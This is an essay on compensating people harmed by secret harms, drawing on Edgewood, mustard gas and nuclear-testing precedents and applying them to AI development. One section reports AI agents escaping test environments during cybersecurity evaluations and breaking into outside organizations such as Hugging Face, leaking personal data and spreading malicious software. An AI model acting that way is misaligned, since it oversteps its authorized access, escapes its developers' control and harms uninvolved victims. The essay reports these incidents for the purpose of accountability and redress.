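# How to compensate people harmed by AI development when the harm must stay secret

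## What a secret harm is, and who has suffered one

Redress is anything people do to put a harm right, such as paying money, providing medical care, acknowledging what happened, apologizing or correcting a record. It usually starts with the injured person publicly describing the injury and its cause. That is impossible with a secret harm, because nobody can fully disclose its existence, cause, location or victims. The US government has faced such harms since the Second World War, chiefly among people who fell ill after nuclear tests, weapons work and military experiments. AI development could produce more, because a full account of how an AI system hurt someone might also teach readers how to repeat the harm.

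Bruce Taylor joined the US Army in 1969 and that August volunteered for a testing program at Edgewood Arsenal, a chemical warfare site in Maryland. He signed a consent form and an oath of secrecy, which he could be court-martialed for breaking. According to *Taylor v. McDonough* (2023), a decision of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit, the tests exposed him to at least a tear gas agent and two drugs that block a chemical messenger in the nerves. On a rifle range he hallucinated that he was killing people. In Vietnam he had flashbacks. He said that when his sergeant sent him to a psychiatric office, the staff treated him like a liar. The Army reduced his rank for sleeping on guard duty, and because of the oath he could not explain that he had been having a flashback. Decades later he sought treatment again, but the provider turned him away, believing he had made up the experiments.

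Taylor was ill and believed he knew why, but the proof was in the Army's files. *Veterans Disability*, a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, records that an Army medical command had the names of all test participants from 1952 to 1975 and lists of the chemicals involved.

### Four things that may be secret

A secret harm can involve hiding that an activity took place, how it does harm, where and when it happened, or who was hurt. These facts call for different remedies, so it helps to ask which ones a claimant is missing.

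Frank Rochelle, another Edgewood subject, had no proof that the tests had happened. When he went to a Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) hospital in the 1970s, the VA said it knew nothing about them. He told Stars and Stripes that when he filed a claim, officials answered that the tests "had never happened" (*Vietnam-era veterans given hallucinogens in secret experiments face VA denials*). He needed an official admission, which can be short. In 2006 the VA wrote to Edgewood participants that they could now tell health care providers what they thought they had received, how they had reacted, and roughly where and when, none of which required publishing a formula.

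Rochelle also knew the drugs only by number, and admitting that tests took place does not help a doctor treat their effects. A volume from the National Academies Press raised the concern that other studies, still classified, could be keeping their subjects from the medical care they need. When the secret is how the harm happened, the government can share it with a few trusted experts who act on the claimant's behalf. President Clinton did this for nuclear weapons workers in Executive Order 13179 of December 2000, reprinted in the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare*. He directed the Energy Department to give the health officials who estimate radiation doses all relevant exposure information, including "restricted data", the legal category for nuclear weapons secrets.

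By 2016 nobody disputed that the Army had tested mustard gas on its own soldiers in the Second World War, or that the gas damages lungs and skin. Arla Harrell said he had been exposed at Camp Crowder in Missouri, but the Pentagon said it had no evidence of individual exposure there. Military Times' *Missouri WWII veteran says he was exposed to mustard gas* (2016) describes a 2012 Army Corps of Engineers document, found by a senator's investigators, that said the gas had been at the camp. The document didn't show that Harrell was exposed to it, and the VA denied his claim for the fourth time in 21 years, as KBIA's *Missouri WWII Vet's Mustard Gas Claim Again Denied* (2016) reported. A claimant in this position needs someone with access to the site's records to confirm a place and a date, and that confirmation can be private. In Taylor's case the government acknowledged that the VA already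 has special processes for former special forces members injured on missions whose existence is still secret.

Sometimes the missing information is who the victims are and how to find them. A VA adviser said the agency could not find most of the mustard gas subjects because the military's records lacked Social Security numbers and addresses. A research librarian at National Public Radio (NPR) took the VA's list, searched public records for two months and found more than 1,200 of them, according to Government Executive's *How an NPR Librarian Outdid VA Researchers in Finding Mustard Gas Victims* (2015). Declassifying more papers would have done little good until somebody searched for the subjects. Secrecy was only part of the cause, since GAO found that the Army had never kept its wartime test records in a form that made the soldiers easy to identify.

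### What a claimant has to prove

Classified information is restricted by law to people with a government security clearance. Illness does not entitle a person to a clearance, so a claimant (the person, survivor or organization asking for compensation) may have no right to read the one file that would settle the claim.

The claimant normally bears the burden of proof, which means they must establish a disputed fact and risk losing if it stays unproven. This is tolerable in an ordinary dispute, since each side can get most of the evidence. When the harm is secret, the government holds the evidence the claimant needs. Before July 1992, a veteran of the mustard gas tests had to prove that his disability came from his service, and GAO found that the VA disallowed many claims because the veterans could not produce evidence of an injury from the gas.

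To prove causation, a claimant usually has to show that they were exposed to the substance and that the exposure, not something else, caused their illness. The cause of the illness is hard to prove even when no records are secret, because many of the illnesses take years to appear and also affect people who were never near a weapons plant. Clinton's order listed long latency periods and inadequate exposure data among the reasons many weapons workers had failed to get compensation from the states.

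Legislators and agencies can lighten a claimant's burden of proof with a presumption, a rule that treats exposure or causation as established once the claimant meets simple listed conditions. The VA's list for mustard gas included skin cancer, leukemia and chronic breathing problems. A veteran with a listed illness no longer had to prove that the gas had caused it, but he still had to prove that he had been exposed, which the Army had kept secret. In an investigation carried by LAist, NPR also interviewed men who met both conditions but whom the VA had refused for years while it asked for more proof. A presumption helps with a secret harm only if it covers the secret fact. The presumption in the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act of 1990 (RECA) does, because it covers exposure as well as causation.

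RECA is also a no-fault program, meaning the government pays for a defined harm without deciding whether anyone was to blame. No-fault payment is common where injuries are frequent and trials are slow, and secrecy adds another reason to use it. Establishing fault requires finding out what officials knew and why they went ahead, and the answers are likely to be in the most sensitive documents. A no-fault program can pay people without anyone examining those documents, but it doesn't establish who was responsible.

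### Secrets that expire and secrets that do not

Governments have good reasons for some of this secrecy. The most durable is what Nick Bostrom, in *Information Hazards* (2011), called an information hazard, a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and so causes harm or enables someone to cause it. One type is the "enemy hazard", in which an adversary grows stronger by learning something. Camouflage for troops in the field is one defense against it. Another is the "data hazard", which lies in specific data, such as the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon or the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen.

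How long the danger lasts matters most for redress, though Bostrom did not arrange his types that way. The position of a column of troops is worth hiding only until the column moves, but a weapon blueprint is as useful thirty years later as on the day someone drew it, and each new reader can use it.

If the secret expires, the government can in principle wait and then settle the claim openly. But claimants tend to wait longer than the danger lasts. The government declassified the mustard gas experiments in 1975 but left the subjects' oath of secrecy in place until 1991, according to The Spokesman-Review's *WWII veterans exposed to toxic gas in secret tests denied benefits*. If others can reuse the secret, waiting doesn't help, and the government has to settle the claim while keeping the secret.

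The facts a claimant needs are often not the ones that are dangerous to reveal. The U.S. Department of Energy's *United States Nuclear Tests* (2015) lists the date and place of every American nuclear test, including simultaneous detonations that the government once kept secret. For some tests, it still doesn't give the yield, or energy released. A person with leukemia who lived near the test site needs the dates and the place, which are of little use to a bomb builder, who needs the design.

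Sometimes even a one-line admission gives something away. Bostrom described an "idea hazard", where the bare idea is enough for a capable developer to work out the details, and noted that merely showing a nuclear bomb to be possible helps others build one. Hiding an idea is also risky, because an adversary who notices the attempt may infer that the idea is valuable. An unexplained payment could attract the same kind of interest.

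### Downwinders, weapons workers and test subjects

Nearly all the practical experience with secret harms comes from three groups of Americans, two of which were injured because of nuclear weapons. The Energy Department counts 1,054 US nuclear tests between July 1945 and September 1992, including 28 conducted jointly with the United Kingdom. Of these, 928 took place at the Nevada Test Site, about 65 miles north of Las Vegas. The Congressional Research Service's *The Radiation Exposure Compensation Act (RECA)* (2026) reports that 100 of the tests there were atmospheric, meaning at or above ground level. They ran from January 1951 to October 1958 and again for ten days in July 1962. The only other atmospheric test in the continental United States was Trinity, the first nuclear test, in New Mexico in 1945.

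Downwinders are people who lived where fallout from those explosions landed. According to the Energy Department's list, every Nevada test before 15 September 1961 produced radioactivity detected offsite, unless the entry for that test states otherwise. The area Congress now recognizes covers all of Utah, Idaho and New Mexico and parts of Arizona and Nevada. It is much harder to say how many people the fallout made ill, because the cancers in question, such as breast, colon and lung cancer, are common. The Justice Department has approved just under 52,000 RECA claims, but that figure also includes uranium workers, test participants and people who lived near nuclear waste, and it excludes everyone who never applied.

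The weapons workers built the bombs as employees of the Energy Department and its predecessors, of contractors, or of private firms that processed radioactive material. According to Clinton's order, "hundreds of thousands" of people had done this work since the Second World War, and thousands of them developed disabling or fatal illnesses. *The Energy Employees Occupational Illness Compensation Program Act (EEOICPA)* (Szymendera, 2022) lists radiation, silica and beryllium, a light metal whose dust can cause a chronic disease, among the hazards they encountered. When Congress passed that act in 2000, it found that officials had put a large number of workers at risk without their knowledge or consent. It also found documents showing that the secrecy was motivated by fear of bad publicity, liability and demands for hazard pay, none of which is a military reason. The Energy Department also had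 a policy of fighting workers' claims in court, which deterred others from filing.

The third group took part in tests and experiments, and some of them volunteered without knowing what the tests involved. The largest set of experiments was the mustard gas program. WGBH's *The VA's Broken Promise to Thousands of Vets Exposed to Mustard Gas* (2015), from the same NPR investigation, reports roughly 60,000 subjects at more than a dozen locations. Army and Navy staff put the agent on some men's skin, locked others in gas chambers and gassed others outdoors in simulated combat. One survivor recalled threats of military prison for anyone who talked, and a group of the men did not go public until 1990. At Edgewood, between 1955 and 1975, the Army tested more than 250 agents on at least 6,700 soldiers according to the appeals court, or nearly 8,000 according to Stars and Stripes. The group also includes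 servicemen and civilians who worked close to atmospheric nuclear tests, for instance by sampling the clouds or cleaning contaminated ships and planes. The true totals are probably higher in all these cases. The Department of Defense's *Chemical Weapons Exposure Project* describes a search that began in January 1993 with mustard gas and lewisite, another blistering agent. Within a year the searchers had significant information that the military had also tested biological agents, and radiation experiments on human subjects had begun to come to light.

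### The tasks of a redress program

A redress program has the same seven tasks, in roughly this order, whichever group it serves. Taylor's claim ran into trouble at most of them.

1. Identify the harm, by connecting an activity with an illness and working out who was at risk. The Army had its list of Edgewood subjects all along.
2. Tell the people harmed. Taylor's letter came in June 2006, 35 years after his discharge.
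3. Choose a forum, meaning the court or agency that will decide. Taylor had only the VA, because the law gives veterans no other route to disability compensation.
4. Set the standard of proof. A VA examiner put Taylor's post-traumatic stress disorder and depression down to Edgewood and Vietnam together, and the VA accepted that as enough.
5. Handle the secret records. When a court wanted the wording of Taylor's oath, the VA asked Edgewood for it and got no reply. The judges had to work from a sample that a Senate committee had published in 1976.
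6. Pay. The VA paid Taylor from February 2007, when it received his claim. He asked for payment from 1971, since the oath had kept him from claiming any earlier.
7. Keep to time. In June 2023 the full appeals court ruled that Taylor was entitled to the starting date he would have had without the oath. He had filed sixteen years before, and a lawyer for other Edgewood veterans has since estimated that fewer than 3,000 of them are still alive.

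## Which harms from AI development could be kept secret

In July 2026 two AI companies began telling outside organizations that AI agents had broken into the organizations' computers. An agent is a program that uses an AI model and other software to carry out tasks with little human direction. These agents had got out of the environments where the companies were testing them. Some of the victims hadn't noticed the break-ins and, like many of the Edgewood veterans, had to be told by those responsible.

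Three other groups could have claims that are hard to make in public. Some workers become ill from disturbing material that a confidentiality agreement forbids them to describe. Attackers may use AI to injure people by a method that others could copy. Governments may harm people with AI that they build or use in secret. The break-ins and the workers' illnesses are well documented, but the other two kinds of harm are so far only foreseeable. The lack of public cases is weak evidence that they haven't happened, since a well-kept secret wouldn't produce any. No known program compensates people for secret harms from AI.

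### Organizations that AI agents broke into

The most severe known break-in was at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that its models had entered Hugging Face's systems during a test of their hacking ability. According to California's lawsuit, about 700 agents took part over two and a half days (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets. OpenAI said the incident had not affected customer data, presumably meaning its own customers' data.

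Accounts differ on who noticed. In July OpenAI wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. But according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI claims it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later. OpenAI has also described two incidents in which the outside testers raised the alarm. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, did so in one, and the security firm Irregular did so in the other.

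The list of victims grew as OpenAI searched its records. By late September it had notified dozens of third parties, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026). A week later the number had passed 100, and the company was searching about 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) for more victims, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026). *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists a code repository, a German wiki and Australian government websites among the places the agents reached. California also alleges that the agents broke into American public agencies, schools and small businesses, according to Focal News' *California Sues OpenAI, Alleging 80+ Agent Escapes* (2026).

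The harm extends beyond the organizations to individuals, some of whom have never dealt with OpenAI. The state says that agents reached employee records containing names, birth dates and addresses. An employee in those files would find out only if OpenAI told the employer and the employer told the employee. Agents also posted some OpenAI users' images to hosting sites, and the company has since removed them.

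Other victims mainly lost time and money. The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit behind Wikipedia, says that OpenAI's agents sent its servers millions of requests. Wikimedia keeps detailed records, but it says only that it believes the traffic may have contributed to an outage in May, when half of outside queries to its database of facts timed out. Novaknown's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Ran up a Bill* (2026) notes that Wikimedia's staff had to work out who was responsible and that its donors bear the cost.

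OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had entered the systems of three organizations, in one case as early as April. In the most serious incident, a model got into a database with several hundred rows of real business data. In another, a model put harmful software online, and it ran on 15 outside systems, including one at a security company that the model had not targeted. Anthropic did not say who owned the other 14. It found the incidents on 23 and 24 July and sent notices on 27 July. The two organizations it reached had not detected anything, and it was still trying to reach the third.

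Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has told the public everything. GovTech's *Anthropic Discloses Three Unauthorized AI Cyber Intrusions* noted that Anthropic did not name the organizations. Anthropic also withheld most of the transcripts to protect the organizations. It promised to release one lightly redacted transcript and was discussing a review by the independent evaluator METR, which would have access to all of them. OpenAI published anonymized summaries. It told California that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing, but by the state's count it had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, or 28 according to Focal News. The state complains that OpenAI otherwise answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

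Outsiders revealed some of the other harms. According to Nolan (2026), OpenAI confirmed what its agents had done to the German wiki only after journalists reported it. Independent researchers then found more websites where agents, seemingly OpenAI's, had acted without permission (Fortune, 2026). US Senator Blumenthal (2026) wrote to OpenAI's chief executive that he was troubled by reports that the company had restricted independent auditing of the failures.

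The European Commission's AI Office also judged the documents that both companies had volunteered to be insufficient and sent them formal requests for information, according to press reports relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The Commission wanted to know, among other things, whether the agents had hit any organizations based in the EU. In early December it was still assessing the replies. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission could open formal investigations that month or in January. Legal experts doubt that the EU's AI Act covers these incidents, since it exempts research.

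Nobody has reported a payment to any of the victims, and neither company mentioned one when it disclosed the break-ins. Both companies offered technical help instead. Anthropic said it was working to repair the damage with the two organizations it had reached, and OpenAI gave Hugging Face access to a program that lets security teams use its models for defense. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked for $100 million of computing power and the public release of the agents' records, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*. He was not suing, according to the headline of TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026).

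Others have sued, but not to get compensation for the victims. A public interest law group sued OpenAI in September (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). It wants a court to stop the agents from hacking again, and OpenAI calls the case meritless (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). California is seeking court orders, penalties of $2,500 per violation, any profits from the alleged violations, and restitution of money or property that OpenAI obtained improperly. That restitution doesn't cover what a hacked organization spent on cleaning up. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales, but a fine doesn't compensate the victims.

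### Workers who may not describe what they saw

Companies pay people to sort violent and sexual material, partly so that software can learn to recognize it. Content moderators do this for social networks, and data labelers do it for AI developers. Many have signed confidentiality agreements.

Selena Scola, a contract moderator, sued Facebook in a California court in 2018, saying that the work had given her post-traumatic stress disorder. Her complaint left out the specific images she had seen, because she feared that Facebook would use her confidentiality agreement against her. Facebook settled in 2020 for $52 million, covering 11,250 current and former moderators in four states. Each was to get at least $1,000 without proving an injury, and those with a diagnosis could claim up to $50,000. YouTube settled a similar suit in 2022 for $4.3 million.

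In Kenya, 185 moderators who had reviewed Facebook posts for the contractor Sama sued both Sama and Facebook's owner, Meta. In December 2024 their lawyers filed medical reports from a Nairobi psychiatrist, who had diagnosed PTSD in more than 140 of the moderators and rated most of the cases severe. Meta had argued that Kenyan courts had no authority over it, and the moderators had to win that point on appeal before a court could consider their injuries.

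The labelers' cases are newer and smaller than the moderators'. Sama also employed Kenyans to label descriptions of sexual abuse and violence for OpenAI, which was building a filter for such text. In 2023, four former workers petitioned Kenya's parliament to investigate their conditions. In January 2025, contractors for Scale AI, an American supplier of training data, sued in federal court in California, alleging that writing and reviewing disturbing prompts had injured them psychologically. The settlements with American moderators remain the clearest precedent for compensating labelers.

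In all these cases, disclosing the secret would do little harm. A worker can name the employer and the illness, and hearing about the images doesn't make a therapist dangerous. But if someone became ill from testing whether a model can help design weapons, an honest account of that work to a doctor or a court might include the outputs the tests were meant to keep from spreading. No such claim is publicly known, but AI developers already employ people to do this testing.

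### Victims of a method that others could copy

Public lawsuits already accuse AI companies of helping people commit violence. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, alleging among other things that ChatGPT had helped users plan multiple killings, according to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). The Florida Attorney General is seeking damages on behalf of the state's people. OpenAI may contest every part of this, but the evidence poses little danger, because a jury would probably learn little new from hearing how someone planned an ordinary killing.

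Suppose someone used a model to design a pathogen and people fell ill. To hold the developer responsible, a survivor would probably have to show that the model gave the attacker important help that was hard to get elsewhere. The best proof would be the attacker's conversation with the model, but it might also serve as instructions for another attack. The more the model contributed, the stronger the survivor's claim would be and the more dangerous the evidence for it. Redacting the dangerous passages would remove the evidence the survivor needs most.

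A cyberattack is easier to deal with than a pathogen, because a record of the attack becomes much less dangerous once engineers have fixed the weakness that the attacker used. A court can usually wait that long. There is no equivalent fix for a pathogen's design. The public record contains no claim of this kind against an AI developer.

### People harmed by classified AI

The public knows little about how governments use AI on classified systems, and some of what it does know is second-hand. In June 2026 Senator Mark Warner described a private briefing from General Joshua Rudd, who leads both the National Security Agency (NSA) and US Cyber Command. Warner said Rudd had told him that Anthropic's Mythos model broke into almost all of "our classified systems" within hours during an authorized test. IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims* found no official NSA statement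 confirming this. Nobody has reported any injury from the test.

A classified AI system could malfunction and hurt a technician, or misidentify a bystander as a target. A contractor's employee could develop PTSD from labeling footage of air strikes for such a system. Any of them might be unable to prove that the system existed, let alone that it had failed. American service members could at least turn to the VA, which already has special processes for injuries on secret missions, but the bystander could not.

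### Hazard, national security and commercial advantage

Three motives account for most of this secrecy. One is the fear that somebody will use the information to do harm. Anthropic withheld transcripts for this reason, to protect the organizations its models had entered, and the reason should lapse once those organizations have secured their systems. Another is national security, when a government fears that an adversary will learn what it can do or where it is weak. The third is commercial advantage. Facebook's confidentiality agreements benefited the company partly by keeping its methods from competitors and unpleasant details from the press.

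It is hard for outsiders to tell whether a developer is keeping a secret for safety or for its own benefit. Suppose a developer refused to hand over records of how it had trained a model, saying that they could speed up other developers. Sharing the records would be hazardous if a faster race makes AI more dangerous. But the developer also benefits when its competitors stay behind, and an outsider can't tell how much each motive counted.

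If an injured person needed those records, the reason for keeping them secret would matter a great deal. Courts routinely handle trade secrets, often by letting the other side's lawyers read them on condition that they tell nobody else, so commercial advantage alone is a poor reason to deny a claimant evidence. A real hazard justifies letting far fewer people read the records. When the reason is national security, a government usually decides who may read them, even if the injured person's dispute is with a company.

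This gives companies a reason to describe commercial secrets as hazards. Officials in the nuclear weapons program also kept secrets for non-military reasons. An outside reviewer could check for this by reading everything and publishing a conclusion without the sensitive details. The review that Anthropic was discussing with METR could work this way, since METR would see all the transcripts.

### How AI harm compares with radiation harm

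Practical experience with secret harms comes largely from nuclear weapons, so it matters how closely harm from AI resembles harm from radiation. The table leaves out classified AI because too little about it is public.

| | Radiation | Agent break-ins | Moderators and labelers | Attacks with AI's help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a measurable dose? | Yes, though often only as a later estimate | No, but logs may show what the agents did | Roughly, from hours worked and items viewed | No |
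| Is the background rate known? | Yes, for common cancers | Partly, since other hackers also steal data | Yes, for PTSD and depression | Not for new kinds of attack |
| Is there a long delay? | Often decades | Weeks or months before some victims knew | Sometimes months or years | Usually not |
| Who is responsible? | The state and its contractors | Private companies | Private companies | The attacker, and perhaps a private company |
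| Would disclosure do damage? | Weapon designs would, dates and places rarely | Until the victims secure their systems | Rarely | Possibly for good |

Officials can estimate the chance that radiation caused a worker's cancer from the worker's dose and the usual rate of that cancer. A cruder version of this method might work for content moderators, because their employers know what they viewed and for how long. It won't work for an attack carried out with AI's help. Officials would have to estimate what the attacker could have done without the model, and the attack may be the first of its kind, with no background rate to compare it to.

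Break-ins by AI agents should be easier to prove than radiation exposure. Few downwinders carried a radiation meter, whereas a developer may have a record of every command its agents issued. But victims can use that record only if the developer keeps it, searches it and is willing to share what it finds. President Clinton could order the Energy Department to give exposure records to the officials who estimated doses, but California had to subpoena OpenAI for its records and says it got very little.

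Because the delay is shorter, fewer claimants will die waiting than among the Edgewood veterans. But that wouldn't help someone whose birth date and address leaked in July 2026 if they suffered identity theft years later and couldn't show which of several leaks the thief had used.

Several private companies now test agents that can break into computers, so a victim may also be unable to tell whose agents were responsible. When independent researchers found the additional websites in September 2026, they could say only that the agents appeared to be OpenAI's. Downwinders, the people exposed to fallout from the Nevada Test Site, always knew whom to blame because the US government ran the site.

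## Deciding what must stay secret and telling the people harmed

The first task in redressing a secret harm is to separate the fact that someone was hurt from the details that are dangerous to reveal. Officials can often disclose the injury and keep those details secret. For example, they can tell a sailor that he was exposed to nerve gas in 1964 without revealing how to make it.

To decide what must stay secret, someone has to go through the facts a claimant needs and ask what a hostile reader could do with each one. US secrecy rules already provide some of the tools. *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which governs most classified information, requires officials to mark which portions of a document are secret. If the secret portion is small, they should put it in a separate addendum whenever practicable, so that the rest can circulate more widely. An accident report could then give the date,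 the building and the names of the people in the room, with any details of a weapon's design in the addendum.

Facts that are harmless separately can be dangerous together, and the order allows officials to classify a compilation that reveals more than its parts. A list of sick workers with their job titles and dates of employment might show what a laboratory was making. Officials would have a reason to withhold that list, but they could still show each worker their own entry.

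Who decides what stays secret also matters. An office that expects to be sued has its own reasons to judge a document dangerous, and American officials wrote down such reasons in the 1940s.

### The 1995 committee and the 1947 memo

In January 1994 President Clinton appointed fourteen private citizens to investigate radiation experiments that the government had sponsored on people between 1944 and 1974. Thirteen were experts in fields such as medical ethics, radiation biology and law, and the fourteenth represented the public. Clinton also asked them to examine cases where the government had deliberately released radiation into the environment for research. He told federal agencies to give them any relevant document, even if it was still secret.

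The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments' *Executive Summary and Guide to Final Report* summarizes what the committee found in hundreds of thousands of documents. The government had sponsored nearly 4,000 experiments, but for most, only fragments of data survived, usually without the subjects' names or doses. Most of the experiments used small amounts of radioactive tracer and probably did no physical harm. However, some tracer studies raised children's risk of thyroid cancer by more than would be acceptable today, and in several other studies patients died soon after receiving much larger doses. The government had also deliberately released radiation several hundred times, though its auditors knew of only thirteen releases in late 1993.

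The committee's best-known discovery is a memo of 17 April 1947 from the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency that had taken over the nuclear weapons program that January. Deseret News' *Fear of suits, bad publicity fueled secrecy* (1994) printed part of it. The AEC told officials to classify as secret any document that mentioned human experiments and "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits".

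The AEC was already doing this with a report on two hospital patients, who were among the eighteen people doctors injected with plutonium during and after the war. In December 1946 a former medical official of the bomb project recommended declassifying the report because it revealed nothing that the rules didn't already allow. According to the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments' *ACHRE Report*, an AEC officer refused in February 1947. The officer thought the patients had probably consented, but the report didn't record their consent, and releasing it without the right paperwork could expose the government to "a devastating lawsuit". That July the directors of two divisions at Argonne National Laboratory argued that releasing the reports on the injections would not damage the national interest. The AEC refused again because the doctors had not given the patients plutonium as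 treatment.

The AEC's new ethics rules made it harder for these patients to learn the truth. In 1947 its general manager required that future experiments offer the patient some hope of benefit and that doctors document the patient's consent. The AEC applied the same conditions when deciding which older experiments to declassify. None of the seventeen earlier plutonium injections met them, so all seventeen stayed secret. Scientists used the results to set safety procedures for plutonium, but the public could not get the main report until 1971.

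In public, AEC officials said that only national security justified secrecy. Presidents made that the formal rule from 1951, but officials evaded it. The Advisory Committee found that they told researchers to keep some unclassified information from the press. As late as the early 1970s, officials reportedly cited bad publicity as a reason to withhold details of the plutonium injections.

Some of the secrecy was justified, but even then agencies often failed to keep records that would let people find out later what had happened to them. Without those records, a government has nothing to declassify decades later. The committee therefore wanted agencies to plan for an eventual public accounting whenever they secretly put people at risk.

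The committee also concluded that the radiation had probably done less damage than the secrecy and the dishonesty that followed (quoted in AIP's *Panel Releases Report on Human Radiation Experiments*, 1995). This was a judgment, since the committee didn't know the doses in most of the experiments.

### Whom the committee wanted to compensate

The Advisory Committee recommended money and a personal apology for two groups. The first was people from whom the government had withheld information to avoid embarrassment or lawsuits, if the secrecy had prevented them from pursuing a grievance. They did not have to prove a physical injury. The committee reasoned that officials had taken away these people's chance to seek justice while they were alive. It wanted the payments to extend to their families because a cover-up also weakens the public's ability to keep the government within the law.

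The people who qualified were the eighteen plutonium patients, a patient known only as Cal-Z whom doctors had injected with zirconium, and the subjects of some wartime whole-body irradiation experiments.

The second group had been physically injured by experiments that offered no prospect of medical benefit, or by controversial treatments that doctors had presented as standard. The committee wanted the government to cover their medical costs, lost income and pain. It did not ask them to prove that they had never consented, because the government had not reliably protected research subjects at the time. It cited as a precedent the awards to victims of MKULTRA, the CIA's secret experiments on people.

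The committee recommended an apology and no money for people who had been experimented on without proper consent but not physically harmed. It put the children in experiments at the Fernald School, a Massachusetts institution, in this category. It required evidence about the particular experiment before recommending an apology, which excluded many subjects because the records were poor.

The government accepted the recommendations on compensation, agreeing that about 70 people deserved it because information had been kept from them. Clinton apologized publicly to all the subjects. The Human Radiation Interagency Working Group's *Building Public Trust*, the government's formal response, reports settlements with the families of sixteen plutonium patients, which were all the families that had come forward. The government could not pay for the 52 people in the other two sets of the first group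 because nobody knew who they were.

The committee's reasoning would also apply to an AI developer that hid an incident to avoid being sued. Hiding the incident would be a second wrong, and a victim could deserve payment for it even if the original damage was small or could no longer be proved.

### The rule against hiding wrongdoing

Executive Order 13526, still in force in August 2025, prohibits officials from classifying information to "conceal violations of law, inefficiency, or administrative error", to prevent embarrassment or to restrain competition. For nuclear secrets, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Classification prohibitions* also bars officials from using secrecy to delay the release of information that bears solely on the environment or on public or worker health. This rule is especially useful to sick workers and downwinders, but the word "solely" leaves a large gap, because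 a worker's exposure record may also reveal something about the weapon.

People with authorized access to a document may challenge its classification, which is the main internal check. Their agency must offer them an impartial review and protect them from retaliation. If they lose, they can appeal to a panel of senior officials from the State, Defense and Justice departments and other parts of government. An agency that loses can appeal to the president, and the information stays secret in the meantime.

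An injured person normally can't start this process, because they have no authorized access to the document. Insiders can, but they seldom win. The Federation of American Scientists (2018) reported that employees had brought hundreds of challenges in a year and that 8% had succeeded. Only one challenge reached the appeals panel in fiscal year 2024, and the panel sided with the agency, according to the Information Security Oversight Office's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025).

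Outsiders can ask an agency to review a document for release and can then appeal to the same panel. They do much better there, but the wait can last years. In 2024 the panel ruled on 33 documents and released 26 of them at least in part. It decided or closed 58 appeals that year, while about 1,200 were waiting. At that pace it would need about twenty years to clear the backlog, even if nobody filed another appeal. One of the appeals it decided had a case number from 2014.

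A person can also sue under the Freedom of Information Act. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Exemption 1* explains that the Act's exemption for secrets covers only records that are "in fact properly classified", so a judge has a reason to examine the classification. But a person who wins such a suit gets documents, not compensation, and judges in damages suits have given the government great latitude since *United States v. Reynolds* in 1953.

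Officials who knowingly or negligently break the classification rules can lose their access to secrets or their jobs. *Security Classification of Information* notes that disobeying an executive order brings administrative penalties but is not in itself a crime. The oversight office also inspects the guides that tell employees what to classify. In 2024 it examined nine and found fault with eight. Three of the nine gave inadequate reasons or left too much to the reader's judgment. In May 2026 the Public Interest Declassification Board's *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* still listed excessive classification among its main concerns.

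These rules don't bind an AI company that is keeping its own secrets. No executive order forbids the company to label an incident report hazardous and withhold it to avoid embarrassment, and the victim has no panel to appeal to. A redress program for AI would need its own rule against withholding information for that reason. It should also let victims request a review, as the American system lets outsiders do, but with a deadline so that requests don't wait for years.

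### Three groups of veterans who learned late

Even when the government is willing to admit a harm, it still has to find the people affected. It has done this poorly for three groups of service members.

| | Mustard gas trials | Edgewood tests | Project 112/SHAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| People exposed | About 60,000 | 6,700 to nearly 8,000 | About 6,200 identified by 2003 |
| Delay before official letters | About 50 years | 31 to 51 years | About 30 to 40 years |
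| How many the government located | 610 of about 4,000 in the harshest tests | The Army had the names, but not current addresses for everyone | At least 600 names missing from the 2003 count |
| What they received | Disability pay if the VA approved a claim | The same, and Army medical care after a 2015 ruling | Disability pay if approved, and VA medical care |

Releasing the mustard gas veterans from their oath in 1991 did little for men who never heard about it. In 1993 the VA promised to find the roughly 4,000 men who had been through the most severe tests. Over the next two decades it wrote to 610 of them, or about 15%, according to the NPR investigation. NPR's librarian found twice as many. In 2016 Senator Claire McCaskill's investigators reported that the VA had denied about 90% of the veterans' claims. A 2017 law named after Arla Harrell, the Missouri veteran, required the VA to review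 claims it had denied.

The Edgewood subjects heard nothing until the VA began writing to them in 2006, even though the Army had kept their names. In 2009 Frank Rochelle, the veteran who had been told that the tests never happened, sued the government with other subjects and the group Vietnam Veterans of America. They asked for information and medical care rather than damages.

Their case rested on the Army's own regulation about the treatment of research volunteers. In 2015 the federal appeals court for the western states ruled that the Army had a continuing duty to tell former subjects anything new that might affect their health, so a single letter isn't enough. It also held that the Army had to provide medical care for injuries from the tests, even though the VA offered care too. When the Army later began taking applications for treatment, forty years had passed since the last test.

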